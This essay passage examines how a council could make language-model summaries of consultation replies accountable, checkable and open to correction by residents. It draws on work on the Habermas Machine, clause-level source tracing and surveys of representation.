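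Comparing a model's summary to a clerk's minutes works only if someone is accountable for the summary, as the clerk is for the minutes. Councillors can correct the minutes at the next meeting and dismiss a clerk who falsifies them. An official would have to sign the model's summary and be able to show which replies support each sentence, which they can't do if they have read only the summary. So although a model can't be held accountable, an official can be accountable for its summary, provided the council makes the text easy to check.

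A separate problem with authorisation is whether residents understand what they agree to. Revel and Pénigaud write that "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". Voters know that each ballot counts once, but residents cannot verify that a model weighted every reply equally. Revel and Pénigaud are concerned with binding decisions, and consent to a summary that officials only read should require less understanding. The night worker needs to know who will read the summary, what they will use it for and how she can object, which she can understand without knowing how the model works.

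Even this modest kind of consent can rest on a mistake. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg to the Habermas Machine experiments. Cohen and Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design, including how it ranks statements, and call for research on how such impressions affect the outcome. A resident who agrees to a machine's involvement because she thinks it is objective hasn't agreed to its developers' choices.

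### What a text can be accurate about

Anyone with access to the replies can check the sentence "Sixty residents want cleaner air" against them, but not "The town wants the street closed, with exceptions", because no resident stated what the town wants.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure that measures it. In their example, four people rank three options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four of the seven votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, b beats a by nine points to eight. The winner changes even though both counts use the same accurately recorded rankings. The result can also depend on the setting, since people may vote differently in public than in secret.

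They conclude that a text about the collective will should work like a compass, which helps a group see possible directions without prescribing a route. A text that claimed to express exactly what the people want would be dangerous, because anyone who objected would seem to be opposing their own will. A text about the collective will gains legitimacy only when people freely judge that it makes sense to them and adopt it as their own.

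A group statement has no record to be checked against, which is a strong reason to deny that accurate content is enough for one. A summary avoids this problem as long as it reports who asked for what, but a small change of wording can bring it back. For example, "Residents want cleaner air and fair access" attributes both requests to every resident, when perhaps nobody wrote both.

### Choices that participants did not make

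People can agree to take part in a process without having any say in its purpose. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises difficulties about what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether the machine is morally inclusive and what idea of rationality it rests on. Volpe regards these as practical questions about people's autonomy.

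Palomo Hernández examines the choices behind the Habermas Machine. The researchers wrote sample questions, had a language model generate more, and then removed those that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. One sample asked whether it would be good to "further increase" corporate taxes, which could imply that they had already gone up a lot. Participants never argued with one another, and the process had to end with a group statement, even if the members' positions were irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández reads Jürgen Habermas as asking people to be open to agreement but allowing a discussion to end without it.

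Some of these objections apply to the experiments more than to the machine. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could use the machine on its own questions, and that much of the criticism also applies to organised deliberation without AI. The complaint about maximising average agreement fits DeepMind's 2022 system better than the later machine, which uses elections. The objection to the goal is harder to answer, because even when residents choose their own question, the procedure still favours the statement with the widest support.

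Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the losing side has to accept such a text. People who lose a majority vote can see the count, but those who dislike a model's statement cannot reproduce the process, inspect it or rule out that another participant manipulated the model with hidden instructions. This objection is weaker against the Habermas Machine's final vote, where members rank the statements themselves, than against its simulated election.

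They also doubt that politics is short of proposals. Everyone in the town already knows the street could be closed with exemptions, and a better-worded version of that option won't help a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers. They would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in public discussion, for example to help people find out what their fellow citizens believe.

### Letting participants answer back

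Letting participants correct the text would give them some of the control that the formalistic view requires. Reboot Democracy includes this among the standards for governments that use AI to listen. Officials should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it.

In one design, the model checks its reading of each reply with the participant before it summarises anything. It could ask the night worker, "You want late deliveries because you work nights. Is that right?" Revel and Pénigaud sketch a system of this kind, in which a model asks people to reflect on their opinions and each person decides whether it has fully captured her view. They warn that the model might influence her opinion. Her approval also covers only the reading of her own reply, so the model could confirm all 100 readings and still leave out deliveries when it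 combines them.

Links from each claim to the original texts can reveal that later error. In Zaghouani's proposed design, software splits the model's text into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens, or roughly 8 to 19 words, and looks for replies with a similar meaning. It then removes the most likely sources and has the model write the clause again. If the clause changes, those replies probably influenced it. A reader could ask where a clause came from and get two numbered replies and a confidence score. A participant could also ask what her own reply influenced.

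Testing a reply's influence by removing it is harder when several people make the same request. If the software removes one night worker's reply, the clause on late deliveries stays because the other four workers still ask for them, so she would appear to have had no influence. The software would have to remove all five replies together. It would also have to repeat the test several times, because a model's wording can change between attempts even when the replies are the same.

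Participants in this design can flag any clause that misrepresents them, with a basic limit of three challenges per round. Members of under-represented groups get

3 + 2 × (1 − p)

challenges, where p is the proportion of representation their group has. If p is 0.05 for the night workers and 0.6 for the supporters, the limits are 4.9 and 3.8. That small advantage may matter less than how a challenge works. An omission leaves no clause to flag, so a night worker whose request is missing must first ask what her reply influenced and find that the answer is nothing. Zaghouani offers all this as a blueprint for testing.

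Checks work best while the participants are still taking part. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2023 project in which people discussed policies on Remesh and a model drafted proposals from the statements with the least disagreement. The organisers chose some drafts, and experts made them clearer. Participants then gave reasons for and against each one, the organisers revised the drafts again, and the public voted on each policy and on the whole set. The Habermas Machine also includes a round of critiques while participants are still involved.

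A final vote protects participants less than a chance to change the draft does. Lazar and Manuali point out that people would probably be more critical if more were at stake, and might prefer another text they never saw.

When a correction fails or comes too late, the council can publish the disagreement. Zaghouani would require every draft to contain at least one minority criticism and a line that names an unresolved conflict, but a model would still write that line. Participants could instead write their own dissent, as judges do when they disagree with a court's ruling. For example, the night workers could write and authorise one short sentence: "We also asked for late deliveries, because we work nights."

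### Who uses the chance to correct

These designs help only if misrepresented people read the text and object. On Habermolt, eight of 91 users had revised an opinion that their delegate wrote. Suppose each resident misrepresented by a summary has the same chance of objecting, about 9 per cent, independently of the others. If the summary misrepresented the five night workers, the chance that at least one would object is 37 per cent. For the 60 supporters, it is over 99 per cent. A system that relies on complaints therefore protects large groups much better than small ones.

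The true rate could well be higher, since many Habermolt users may have had nothing to correct. A council can also improve the odds by asking every participant directly, "Is your main point in this draft?" If each night worker had a 60 per cent chance of answering, the council would hear from at least one of them 99 per cent of the time.

The draft also has to be readable. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official language for older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. A summary written in the same style would leave many of the people most at risk of misrepresentation unable to check it.

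### What people want from a representative

Some people may refuse to take part if AI is involved. Sharoff reports a survey in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation. They were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The survey didn't test any AI output, so people might change their minds after seeing a good summary. The Habermas Machine's good ratings don't show whether others would refuse, because everyone who gave them had already agreed to take part.

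This kind of reluctance can make a summary misleading even when it is faithful to the replies. Suppose ten of the town's 25 opponents distrust AI and don't write in. The council then reads that 60 residents support the closure and 15 oppose it, a ratio of four to one instead of 2.4 to one. Links and corrections wouldn't expose the problem, because the missing opponents are not in the record. Promising that an official will read the replies and answer for the summary might persuade some of them to write in, and an organiser could test this by including the promise in only some invitations.

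To study what makes people feel represented by members of a citizens' assembly, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues showed 1,151 people in the United Kingdom pairs of invented candidates and asked which one would represent them better (*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, September 2026). The profiles listed seven characteristics, including age, ethnicity and region. Profiles for a general assembly also gave the candidate's party, and those for an assembly on climate change also gave the candidate's level of concern about the climate.

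Sharing a party mattered most for the general assembly, and sharing a level of climate concern mattered most for the climate assembly. When another 576 people saw both characteristics for a climate assembly, party had the largest effect, followed by climate concern and then the demographic characteristics. In general feedback, some people in the first survey questioned whether demographic resemblance mattered and stressed shared views and ways of reasoning instead.

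This suggests that people care more about sharing views with a representative than sharing a background, which is encouraging for summaries that report views accurately. But the survey described a good representative as someone who "shares your background, experiences, and concerns", which encourages people to look for similarity. It also didn't compare forms of authorisation, since the profiles did not differ in how candidates would get their seats or whether they would have to report back. Varying those details would show how much similarity people would give up for a representative who has to answer to them.

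Kalayci and colleagues also simulated selecting assemblies from their first group of respondents. Panels balanced by demographics and party matched the group's range of climate concern no better than random draws did. Organisers who want a particular concern represented therefore need to recruit for it directly. A random panel of 20 of the town's residents would have a 32 per cent chance of including no night worker, however accountable its members were. A summary of all 100 replies would at least be drawn from a record that includes the night worker's request.
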